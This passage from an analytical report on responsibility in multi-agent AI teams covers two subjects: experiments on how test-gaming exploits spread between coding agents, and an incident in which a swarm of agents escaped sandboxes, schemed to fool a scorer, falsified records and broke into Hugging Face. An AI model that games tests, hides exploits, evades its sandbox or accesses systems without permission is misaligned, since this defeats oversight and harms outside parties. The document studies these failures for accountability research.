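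Chen and colleagues state that an exact replay requires a record of everything that affects what happens next. Random events outside the record are acceptable if the replay can draw them again with the same probabilities. If the investigator can neither restore nor redraw something that affects what happens next, C3's guarantee no longer applies. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, give irreversible operations and changing external services as examples, and note that an investigator would need environment snapshots and random seeds as well as the text.

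Restoring a snapshot can't undo some actions. If an agent sent an email or made a payment, replaying the episode with live tools would repeat the action, perhaps hundreds of times. CAR's demonstrations use simulated tools, and Shah treats real tools with side effects as outside its scope. An investigator can also simulate the service, but if the simulation responds differently from the real service, the agents may behave differently too, and the measured effects would then apply to the simulation rather than the original episode.

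## Who is responsible when one agent learns the exploit from another?

Replay can show that the coder's configuration file caused the pass, but not where the coder got the idea. Suppose the coder found the trick in a folder of the team's earlier solutions, where a different coder had left it a week before. The coder that left the trick is the source agent, and the one that reused it is the adopting agent. Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University tested whether exploits spread between coding agents this way. They varied the source and adopting agents separately, which makes it possible to examine how much each contributed.

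### When an exploit counts as confirmed

Hu and colleagues count a submission as a confirmed exploit only if it meets three conditions:

- It contains one of three known tricks: ending the test run early with a report of success, returning an answer that counts as equal to any other, or changing the test report through a configuration file.
- It passes the ordinary tests, which all three tricks can fool.
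- It fails the strict check, which none of them can.

No single condition is enough to identify an exploit. A trick in the files may never run, or may be unnecessary because the program works anyway. An honest, working program also passes the ordinary tests, and an honest program with a bug fails the strict check. Even passing the ordinary tests and then failing the strict check is not conclusive, because the strict check can be wrong. To test the combination, Hu and colleagues read 400 submissions that met all three conditions, and all 400 were exploits.

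They did not report a similar check for exploits that the conditions miss, though some must exist. A program that memorises the test answers also passes the strict check, because that check uses the same inputs, and the source models sometimes wrote such programs. The rates below are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. A model that reads the code might find such cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little.

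### Trained sources and clean adopters

Hu and colleagues made the source agents by first training two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the tricks and called them misaligned. The models then had some ordinary instruction training, followed by 500 steps of reinforcement learning in which the ordinary tests provided most of the reward. Both learned to cheat, the Qwen source mainly by using the configuration file and the Gemma source mainly by ending the test run early.

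The sources' reasoning was poor evidence of what they were doing. The Qwen source hid or disguised the trick in about 30% of its exploits, and the Gemma source hid it in all of them. In a related experiment, a smaller Qwen model learned to cheat under a prompt condemning the tricks. It could still identify them as cheating, but tended to describe its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

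The adopters were 14 models that had not been through this training. Each received a new problem and k of the source's passing solutions to other problems, with a note that all of these solutions had passed the automated grader. It then had one attempt at the new problem, without feedback. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade exploits. The table gives the percentage of submissions that were confirmed exploits when k was 5.

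| Adopting agent | Qwen source | Gemma source | Qwen control (documents, no reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0 | 28.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen source's trick spread more easily because a configuration file looks like a normal part of a test setup, whereas a command that ends the program looks out of place.

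Another kind of control source had the reinforcement learning but not the documents. Across both kinds of control and all 14 adopters, the exploit rate never rose above 2.1%. A further control used models that lacked the special training but were told to use the trick and encourage others to adopt it. The Gemma version cheated about as often as the trained source, and adopters copied it at similar rates. The Qwen version rarely managed the trick, so adopters had little to copy. Adopters therefore seem to respond to the code they read, regardless of how the source came to write it. An investigator can establish that an exploit spread without knowing the source's training history, but would need that history to decide who should answer for the source.

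### Changing the source and changing the adopter

The exploit needs both a source that demonstrates it and an adopter disposed to copy it, just as the exploit in the running example needs both the coder and the tester. With the Qwen source and Claude Opus 4.7 as the adopter, the exploit rate is 73.6%. Replacing the source with its control lowers the rate to 0, and keeping the source but replacing the adopter with GPT-5.5 lowers it to 0.2%. Blaming either agent alone explains only one of these two drops.

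Leave-one-out credit would again give almost the whole amount to each. For Shapley values, let the reference source be the control and the reference adopter be GPT-5.5. In percentage points,

source: ½ × (73.6 − 0) + ½ × (0.2 − 0) = 36.9

adopter: ½ × (73.6 − 0.2) + ½ × (0 − 0) = 36.7.

If the reference adopter is Claude Opus 5, which also copies the exploit fairly often, the source's value rises to about 45 and the adopter's falls to about 29. The division of responsibility therefore depends on how much resistance one expects of an ordinary agent, which the experiment can't determine.

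A low adoption rate may also reflect a lack of skill, as Hu and colleagues point out. Most of the open-weight adopters rarely copied the trick, and some may not have recognised it or been able to reproduce it. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so inability is a less likely explanation in its case.

These rates describe many attempts, but an investigator may have one exploit and want to know whether the adopter learned it from the source. Let p₁ be the exploit rate after exposure and p₀ the rate without it. At least

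(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the exploits after exposure would not have happened without it. For Claude Opus 4.7 this is 100%, because it never cheated after reading the control's code. The answer was less clear in the faulty-test experiments of *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44% of the time when the team's record contained no cheating, and 96% of the time when it contained one accepted cheat. The fraction is then 52/96, or about 54%. Almost half of the agents that cheated after seeing the cheat might have done so anyway. For gpt-4.1, whose rate rose from 9% to 86%, the fraction is about 90%. Comparing the two programs may not help either, because in one of the experiments every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

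The problem of the two coders recurs when an agent learns the exploit from several sources. With three accepted cheats in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 94% of the time. Removing one would presumably leave the rate between 86% and 94%, so each source's leave-one-out credit is at most 8 percentage points. Removing all three would lower the rate by 85 points. The Shapley value gives each source about 28 points.

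The label on a cheat also affects whether agents copy it. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying of the same code fell from 96% to 68%, so whatever marked the cheat as accepted had also contributed. Hu and colleagues' adopters likewise read that every example had passed. The agents in these experiments were explicitly told not to cheat, so those that copied broke a rule, and the case against them is stronger than the case against Hu and colleagues' adopters.

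An investigator should be wary of assuming that a model will behave in one setting as it did in another. In these experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Every OpenAI model in the experiments cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. The two sets of experiments used different model versions, tasks and instructions, so it is hard to say which difference explains the reversal.

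### Feedback and plans

GPT-5.5 seems almost never to adopt the exploit when it has one attempt. Hu and colleagues also gave adopters up to eight rounds to read the test output and revise their code if their first submission failed. The figures below are for the Qwen source with ten examples.

| Adopting agent | Exploits on a single attempt | Exploits during feedback, if the first attempt failed |
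|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The feedback column covers only tasks on which the first attempt failed, and it counts a task if the model uses the exploit in any later round. Claude Opus 4.7's figure falls partly because an exploit that worked on the first attempt ended the episode, which excluded that task from the column. Still, GPT-5.5 could see the exploit from the start and rarely used it until honest attempts had failed. An investigator who tested it with single attempts would wrongly conclude that it does not adopt exploits.

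The sources could also pass on the exploit as planners, although they had trained only as coders. About 72% of the Qwen source's plans contained instructions for the coder to cheat, nearly always stated openly. With an ordinary Qwen planner, the coder almost never produced an exploit, even when it could retry with feedback up to 16 times. This suggests that failure alone seldom leads these coders to invent the exploits. The next table compares the two routes for the Qwen source. The last column counts a task if any attempt was an exploit.

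| Adopting agent | From five code examples | From a plan, one attempt | From a plan revised after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 16.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 12.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The order of the models is nearly reversed when they are given a plan instead of examples. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the trick from examples but often carried it out when a plan told it to, so it had at least some of the necessary skill. Claude Opus 4.7 picked up the trick from examples without being told to imitate them, but mostly did not follow a plan that spelled it out.

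This matters for blame because the coders had instructions to implement the plan. A coder that obeys is doing its assigned job, so the planner bears more responsibility than a source whose old code happens to be in a shared folder. (The earlier formula, which divides an effect among the agents it passes through, would give the planner a share of 0, so comparison with an honest planner is a better measure here.) Blame is harder to assign for the Gemma source's plans, because about 31% of those that included an exploit presented it as a legitimate step, and a coder that followed one might not have understood that it was using an exploit.

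### Chains that continue after the source has left

An adopter can become a source. Hu and colleagues built chains of six adopters, with a single model running each chain. Only the first adopter read the original source's code, and each later one read passing solutions by the agent before it. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits along the chain. On problems that the model usually failed without cheating, several chains kept passing the exploits on, and in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains that began with the Gemma source, exploits became more common.

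Hu and colleagues explain the difference with a propagation factor. Let x be the fraction of exploits among the passing solutions that one agent hands to the next. If x is small, the chance that k examples include exactly one exploit is about kx. The next agent then cheats with probability θ₁, so it produces about kθ₁x exploits per attempt. It also produces about u₀ other passing solutions per attempt, where u₀ is its success rate when it sees no exploits. The new fraction is therefore about Rx, with

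R = kθ₁ / u₀.

Let R be the factor by which the exploits' share of solutions is multiplied at each hand-over while exploits are rare. Exploits spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five example solutions and, when one of them is an exploit, copies it 10% of the time. If the agent solves 40% of the problems honestly, R is 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25. If it solves 80% honestly, R is 0.625. Starting from 1% of solutions, six hand-overs would raise the exploits' share to about 3.8% when R is 1.25 and lower it to about 0.06% when R is 0.625.

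The agents in these two chains are equally willing to cheat. They differ only in how many honest solutions they pass on, which depends on their ability and on how hard the problems are. An engineer who gives a team problems it mostly can't solve therefore helps an exploit spread. A weak coder may also pass on more cheating than a strong one without being any more inclined to cheat.

The formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example and that their habits stay the same along the chain. If some agents invent the exploit themselves, as in the experiments with faulty tests, it can't die out completely. Exploits can also grow when R is below 1 if the initial fraction is large.

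Hu and colleagues tested the prediction by mixing honest solutions into the code that Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed on. They calculated that R would fall to 1 when about 53% of the candidate solutions were added this way. Exploits spread when no honest solutions were added, persisted when the added share was 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%.

Agents in the middle of a chain changed the exploit as they passed it on. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents began to put the command that ends the test run inside normal-looking code, with comments explaining why it was needed, and these comments became more frequent and more persuasive. On hard problems, R was about 3.4 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) for exploits with such comments and below 1 for those without. Other models also copied the exploit much more often from the sixth agent than from the Gemma model that began the chain. Given five examples, Qwen3-235B copied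 it 66.9% of the time from the sixth agent and 12.1% from the Gemma model. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 41.1% and 15.2%.

The original source is probably still a cause of every exploit in the chain, since Gemini 3.1 Pro produced none when it saw only honest examples. But the agents that added the justifications made the exploit far more likely to spread. Retraining the original source would no longer help, so the engineer would have to remove the exploits from the shared code.

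Exposure to a cheat can also affect an agent's behavior in a later episode, and an investigator who read only that episode's log would not find the source. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

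The same study followed exploits through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds if the planted honest agents said nothing, but was 12% if they posted warnings. By the but-for test, silence was a cause of some of the cheating. But honest agents could also encourage cheating by accident. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. Counterfactual credit would assign part of that difference to the six teammates even though they did what they should have done, which is a good reason not to treat such credit as blame.

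### Agents that spread an exploit without writing one

Some teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to coders. Hu and colleagues gave orchestrators a choice between a source agent and three clean coders, and showed them each coder's earlier submissions, test results, size and cost. Several orchestrators chose the source more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model with the same label, size and cost. Some did so even when they weren't shown size and cost. The orchestrators relied on the test results, and the source had passed more tests.

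An orchestrator like this writes no code, so it would escape blame in a search for the agent that wrote the exploit. Its contribution shows up only across many tasks. Suppose a source cheats on 80% of its tasks and the other three coders never cheat. If the orchestrator divides 100 tasks evenly, there are 20 exploits, but if it sends 60 of them to the source, there are 48. The orchestrator's leave-one-out credit, measured against an even division, is 28 exploits. It isn't a pure bystander, because it could have read the submissions and noticed the trick, but its job was to choose a coder, not to inspect the code.

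An aggregator combines several coders' work into one final submission. In Hu and colleagues' test, it received four anonymous candidates and their pass/fail results. One candidate came from a source agent. The percentages below show how often the final submission was a confirmed exploit on tasks where the source agent's candidate had passed.

| Aggregator | Source | No clean candidate passed | A clean candidate also passed |
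|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen | 23.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma | 12.8 | 0.5 |

Most of the other aggregators kept few exploits or none. These two kept the exploit mainly when it was the only candidate that passed the tests, so they may have been following the test results rather than preferring the exploit. But they could read the code, and most other models given the same candidates rejected or replaced it. The aggregator is more responsible than the orchestrator because it chose the code that the team delivered.

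A verifier, like the tester in the running example, has the clearest duty, since its task is to decide whether a submission is a genuine solution. The verifiers in these experiments blocked most exploits, but most verifiers approved more of them when told that all the tests had passed. If a verifier approves an exploit after being told this, some of the responsibility belongs to the engineer who chose to show it a test result that the exploit had falsified.

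### What review prevented, and what it cost

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review on teams with the Qwen source as planner. When coders had to check their own work before submitting it, every model produced fewer exploits, but most still produced some. Adding a separate verifier that could send work back with comments also reduced the number of exploits delivered, whichever model served as verifier, and several models let almost none through.

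The verifiers, including those that let through few or no exploits, also rejected genuine solutions. Suppose that 5 of 100 passing submissions are exploits, and a verifier rejects 95% of the exploits and 10% of the working programs. It would stop about five exploits and reject nine or ten working programs. A coder can resubmit after a rejection, so not all of that work is lost.

Strictness alone does not stop an exploit from spreading. If only approved solutions reach the next agent, the propagation factor becomes

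R × (share of exploits approved) / (share of other passing solutions approved).

A verifier that approves half of everything leaves R unchanged, because it rejects exploits and other solutions at the same rate. With R at 3.4, the verifier has to approve exploits less than 29% as often as other solutions to stop exploits from spreading. If it approved 30% of exploits and 90% of other solutions, it would only reduce R to about 1.13, and exploits would still spread slowly.

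The formula also requires rejected code to disappear. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record with their labels, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Some of those 59 may have cheated even without seeing them. The reviewer did almost everything its task required, so responsibility for any further spread lies more with whoever left the rejected code where other agents could read it.

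Warnings worked better before a cheat had gained acceptance. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted in the record. A warning note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference. An honest agent that left only such a note, or spoke up after the cheat was accepted, may have had little chance of stopping the exploit, so an investigator should not count the failure to stop it heavily against that agent.

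## What evidence do the methods need, and was it available in a real incident?

Each method from the earlier sections needs different evidence. In the table below, "model of the environment" means a model that predicts how files, tools and outside services will respond. "Either" marks two ways to get the same information. To find out how a different team would have performed, one can calculate the result from the agents' policies and a model of the environment, or run the AI models again from a restored state.

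| Method | Measure of the intended objective | Record of who did what | Agents' policies | Model of the environment | Restorable states | Access to the models | Origin of shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, COMA and Shapley credit | Yes | Yes | Either | Either | Either | Either | No |
| Causal definitions and degrees of responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
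| Reading the trace | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Helps |
| Fixed rules for each agent's actions | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Helps |
| Probes of activations | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Replay | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Helps |
| Comparing source and adopting agents | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Missing evidence rarely makes a method useless, but it changes what the method can establish. Without a measure of the intended objective, the credit formulas and replay can use only the proxy reward, so they count the coder's configuration file as good work. Missing evidence affects fixed rules least, although they can't show whether the team needed to cheat.

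An incomplete record mainly limits conclusions about a single episode. Suppose the log shows that an agent added the configuration file but not which one. An investigator could run the team many times and might find that the coder adds such files in half of its attempts and the planner never does, which would make the coder the likely author. If the team has two identical coders, rerunning it doesn't help identify which one added the file, and neither gets any blame under the Blackstone rule.

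Simple mechanisms are enough to answer some questions of cause even if the policies are unknown. An investigator can see that the pass depended on the configuration file without knowing how the coder usually behaves, but would need the policies to tell whether the coder had a backup plan or whether another agent would have cheated in its place. The methods also need a model of the environment. In the running example, that only requires understanding one testing tool, but an episode that involves other companies' servers is much harder to model.

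An investigator who has the models but no restorable states can build a similar task and count how often the exploit happens there. This measures how the agents tend to behave, not what caused the recorded episode. An investigator who has the files but not the models can't use probes, but can still replay the step that involves no language model by deleting the configuration file by hand and running the tests again.

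If the source of a shared message is unknown, investigators can identify the coder that used a trick but not the agent that supplied it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large number of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a particular program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

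OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents all obtained software packages from one shared service, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most of these agents seem to have had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way.

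Within hours, the agents on the board had a way to work out any flag without attacking the program. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. So hundreds of them spent days on joint projects to make the scorer accept their results. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a search for information about the scorer, and about 700 agents took part in it.

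The proxy reward was a pass from the scorer, and the intended objective was a genuine attack through the specified weakness. On an impossible task the intended value is always 0, so any pass would have produced a gap of 1 between the proxy and intended values. Unlike the planner, coder and tester, these agents had no team reward. Each had its own task and score, and they became a group without any designer putting them together. Two outcomes also need explaining, the attempts to cheat the scorer and the attack on Hugging Face.

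### Who did what

An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July. It had concluded that its own task was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. The next day, PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face, because it wanted to see a restricted dataset there. Wijk and colleagues think this request started the search for login details.

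It is unclear whether the founder passes the but-for test. Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, without the founder knowing. If the founder had done nothing, the others might have gathered there instead, so its leave-one-out credit might be close to 0. The founder's position is much like that of one of two coders who both rigged the tests. A definition of actual cause that allows for such cases would probably still count the founder as a cause, since the messages behind the attack went through its board.

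About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI redacted. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator of the attempts to cheat. It sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with the share falling from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Recipients often delegated parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator.

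With a sample of only 30, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. These figures also measure how widely the coordinator's instructions spread, not how much they changed what the agents did. Many agents were already working on the same projects when the coordinator arrived, so calculating its contribution would require knowing what they would have done without it.

The coordinator sent some assignments related to the attack on Hugging Face but did not lead it. An agent called 38148c found working login details on 10 July, and early the next morning discovered how to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Another agent reproduced this and posted it, and hundreds switched to the attack. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's main coordinators. An investigator would therefore name different agents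 as leaders of the cheating and of the attack.

Most participants would receive almost no individual credit for the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time it began, more than 90% soon joined, and removing any one of them would probably have changed nothing. If each of the 700 participants could have carried out the attack alone, each one's degree of responsibility would be only 1/700. 38148c is more likely to have made a difference. But OpenAI's technical report mentions an agent that found a separate way to extract a limited amount of data on the same day, so another agent might have got in eventually.

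Wijk and colleagues had a language model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators had no time to check these tags carefully. If the tags are roughly right, most agents joined without an order, and the coordinators are responsible more for how the attack proceeded than for how many agents took part.

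Individual agents did not behave consistently either. Agent 38148c, which had done much to make the attack possible, vetoed another agent's plan to email a dataset's owner, saying it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The other agent obeyed. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and took no part in it.

A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered telling a human and none tried. Some noted that they had no user to notify. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra pointed out that they had internet access by then and could have sent an email. If one warning would have ended the attack, every agent's silence was a but-for cause, so responsibility depends on which agents had the job of reporting, as it did with the planner that ignored the coder's file. According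 to the agents' own reasoning, none had an instruction to report.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. The founder and the coordinator had the same task. The coordinator may have differed from the other agents in little more than its large budget and when it arrived. Identifying the coordinator helps explain the episode but does not help in choosing which agent to retrain, because another copy of the same model could have taken over the role.

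### Why "who gained the reward?" is a poor test

Although the agents had separate scores, many risked or gave up their own for the group, so looking for the culprit among those whose scores went up would be misleading.

The coordinator had some long-running agents find others with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. In one kind of experiment, an agent arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after the agent had submitted its answer. By then it had stopped running, so it could not use what the others learned. In another, an agent tried to shut down the program it was supposed to attack. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in these experiments.

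Recruiters could be forceful. An agent called KAM1196A agreed to an experiment, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. The recruiter replied that KAM1196A had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment. If it did, the recruiter bears some responsibility, but an investigator could not tell that from either agent's score.

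How much the volunteers gave up depends on whether we use their own estimates or the scorer's actual rules. Many had already seen a flag they had not earned and wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted it and passed. Suppose one of these agents put its chance of passing at 5% and then ruined its task for an experiment. It gave up 0.05 of a pass by its own estimate, but a full pass under the scorer's actual rules.

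Agent 49903 was the first to propose the experiments on the scorer, and it inspired several others to take the risk. It then decided that a failed experiment could keep it from passing, and removed its own set-up minutes before submitting. If 49903 passed, a search for the winners would find it because it had protected its score, although its real contribution was the idea. The search would miss the agents that carried the idea out.

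It is also uncertain whether any agent gained much. During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents found no general way to fool the scorer they imagined. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, apparently because an outside process shut them down. The eleven agents that an analysis model had rated as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by then, probably without having submitted anything. The investigators did not look closely at what the remaining agents submitted, so there are no scores from which to calculate each agent's gap. The break-in harmed Hugging Face whether or not any agent passed its task.

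Members of this group had an unusually good opportunity to free-ride, because anyone could read the board without contributing and no agent's score depended on helping. Some did concentrate on their own tasks, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agent encouraging others to do the general work while it pursued its own interests. Most newcomers joined a project already under way. The investigators did not search systematically for free-riders, so they may have missed a few.

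### How complete were the records?

The outside investigators had good records of what the agents did, but little else on the list of evidence.

| Evidence | What the outside investigators had |
|---|---|
| Measure of the intended objective | Clear in principle, but no study of the final submissions |
| Record of who did what | About 1,300 transcripts, with slightly over 90% of the activity on the main board |
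| Agents' policies | For 95% of the agents, only what the transcripts revealed |
| Model of the environment | Explanations from OpenAI's researchers |
| Restorable states | None reported |
| Access to the models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Origin of shared messages | Authors identifiable for nearly all messages on the main board, but not on earlier boards |

They could therefore read traces, apply fixed rules and follow a message from its author to its readers, but they could not calculate individual credit and could apply the causal definitions only informally.

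To check how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They found it for 93. For six more they identified a likely author but not the action, and for one they found nothing. They conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the messages. The transcripts record a smaller share of the agents' activity, because many break off early or lack stretches that were lost when the system reset an agent's workspace. The main board's records also omit messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, though these were probably only a small part of the traffic.

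The check mattered because the first transcripts had been far less complete. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Such a search also favours agents that carried out the attack over agents that organised the earlier cheating. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that at this stage the team could see agents issuing orders and vetoes, but did not know whether these had any effect or were a kind of play-acting. The joint projects and the volunteers' part in them became clear only on the third visit, when the investigators had the nearly complete set. From the first collection alone, an investigator could have said that the agents attacked Hugging Face but would have had trouble saying who led them.

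Names on the board were weak evidence of authorship because anyone could post under any name. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage rather than an agent. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. The agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. Signatures were unnecessary when a transcript showed an agent writing the message, but the board's contents alone would have been much less reliable. OpenAI reports that many of its workloads shared a login for the package service until early July, so the login could not show which agent had used it.

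With good transcripts, investigators can distinguish copying from independent discovery. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Later, a third agent inspected a mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own. The third was an adopting agent, but the second was not, although a list of mailboxes in order of creation would suggest that both had copied the first.

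This kind of comparison depends on knowing the order of events, but the transcripts didn't record when each action happened. OpenAI supplied only approximate start and end times. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. The method is less reliable where known times are sparse, especially near the start or end of a transcript. The estimates are accurate enough to show that the founder preceded the coordinator by hours, but perhaps not to show which of two agents made a discovery first if they were minutes apart.

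About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The agents meant to deceive the scorer, not a human investigator, and every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious test. An early search for deception still missed these cases, and a later one missed at least one known case. The agents' recorded reasoning often made clear what they were doing, which is a good reason to keep it alongside the record of actions. A fixed rule that trusted the record of actions would have no other evidence to check it against. Wijk and colleagues think that extensive falsification would have left intermediate cases for them to find, but they cannot rule out that they missed something subtler.

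### No access to the main model

Replay was impossible because the investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either. Deactivating the model may have been sensible for security, but it removed the most direct way to test a claim about causes. Nobody could rerun the model from the point in the founder's transcript just before the first message and count how often it started a board.

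The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol. In principle, they could put it in the situation of one of the few agents that ran on it, but those agents had spent days responding to messages from copies of the missing model. A full replay would need that model too, along with the package service, the board and a simulation of Hugging Face's servers as they were in July.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Wijk and colleagues received less than this. They got nearly complete transcripts for one week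 and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. These sources show what the agents did, but most of the missing items are those that would show why they did it.

The transcripts still settled one question about motive, because the agents' reasoning showed that most of them mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked. The Decoder, writing before the investigation, had reported that their goal was to steal test solutions. The motive affects what each agent could have foreseen and which repair would help. Hiding the solutions better, for example, would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

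### An analyst that had taken part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The investigators checked samples by hand, but the agents' analysis was more than a thousand pages long, and they say that in practice they had to defer to it to a substantial extent.

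The first analysis agent made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change, with an innocent-looking description, to a private project at Hugging Face. The analysis agent did not plainly describe this as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

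This kind of bias matters more for assigning responsibility than for building a timeline. An analyst that accepts the board's approval as a justification will tend to find that nobody did much wrong, and will most readily excuse the agents that wrote most about their reasons. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, but Cotra said they would have found it very hard to notice if the model had held back the most worrying material. They could have reduced this risk by having another developer's model repeat some of the searches, although that model might share the same habits. The report does not say whether OpenAI would have allowed this.

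### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, and how the behaviour arose in training were out of scope. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it allowed the report to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning.

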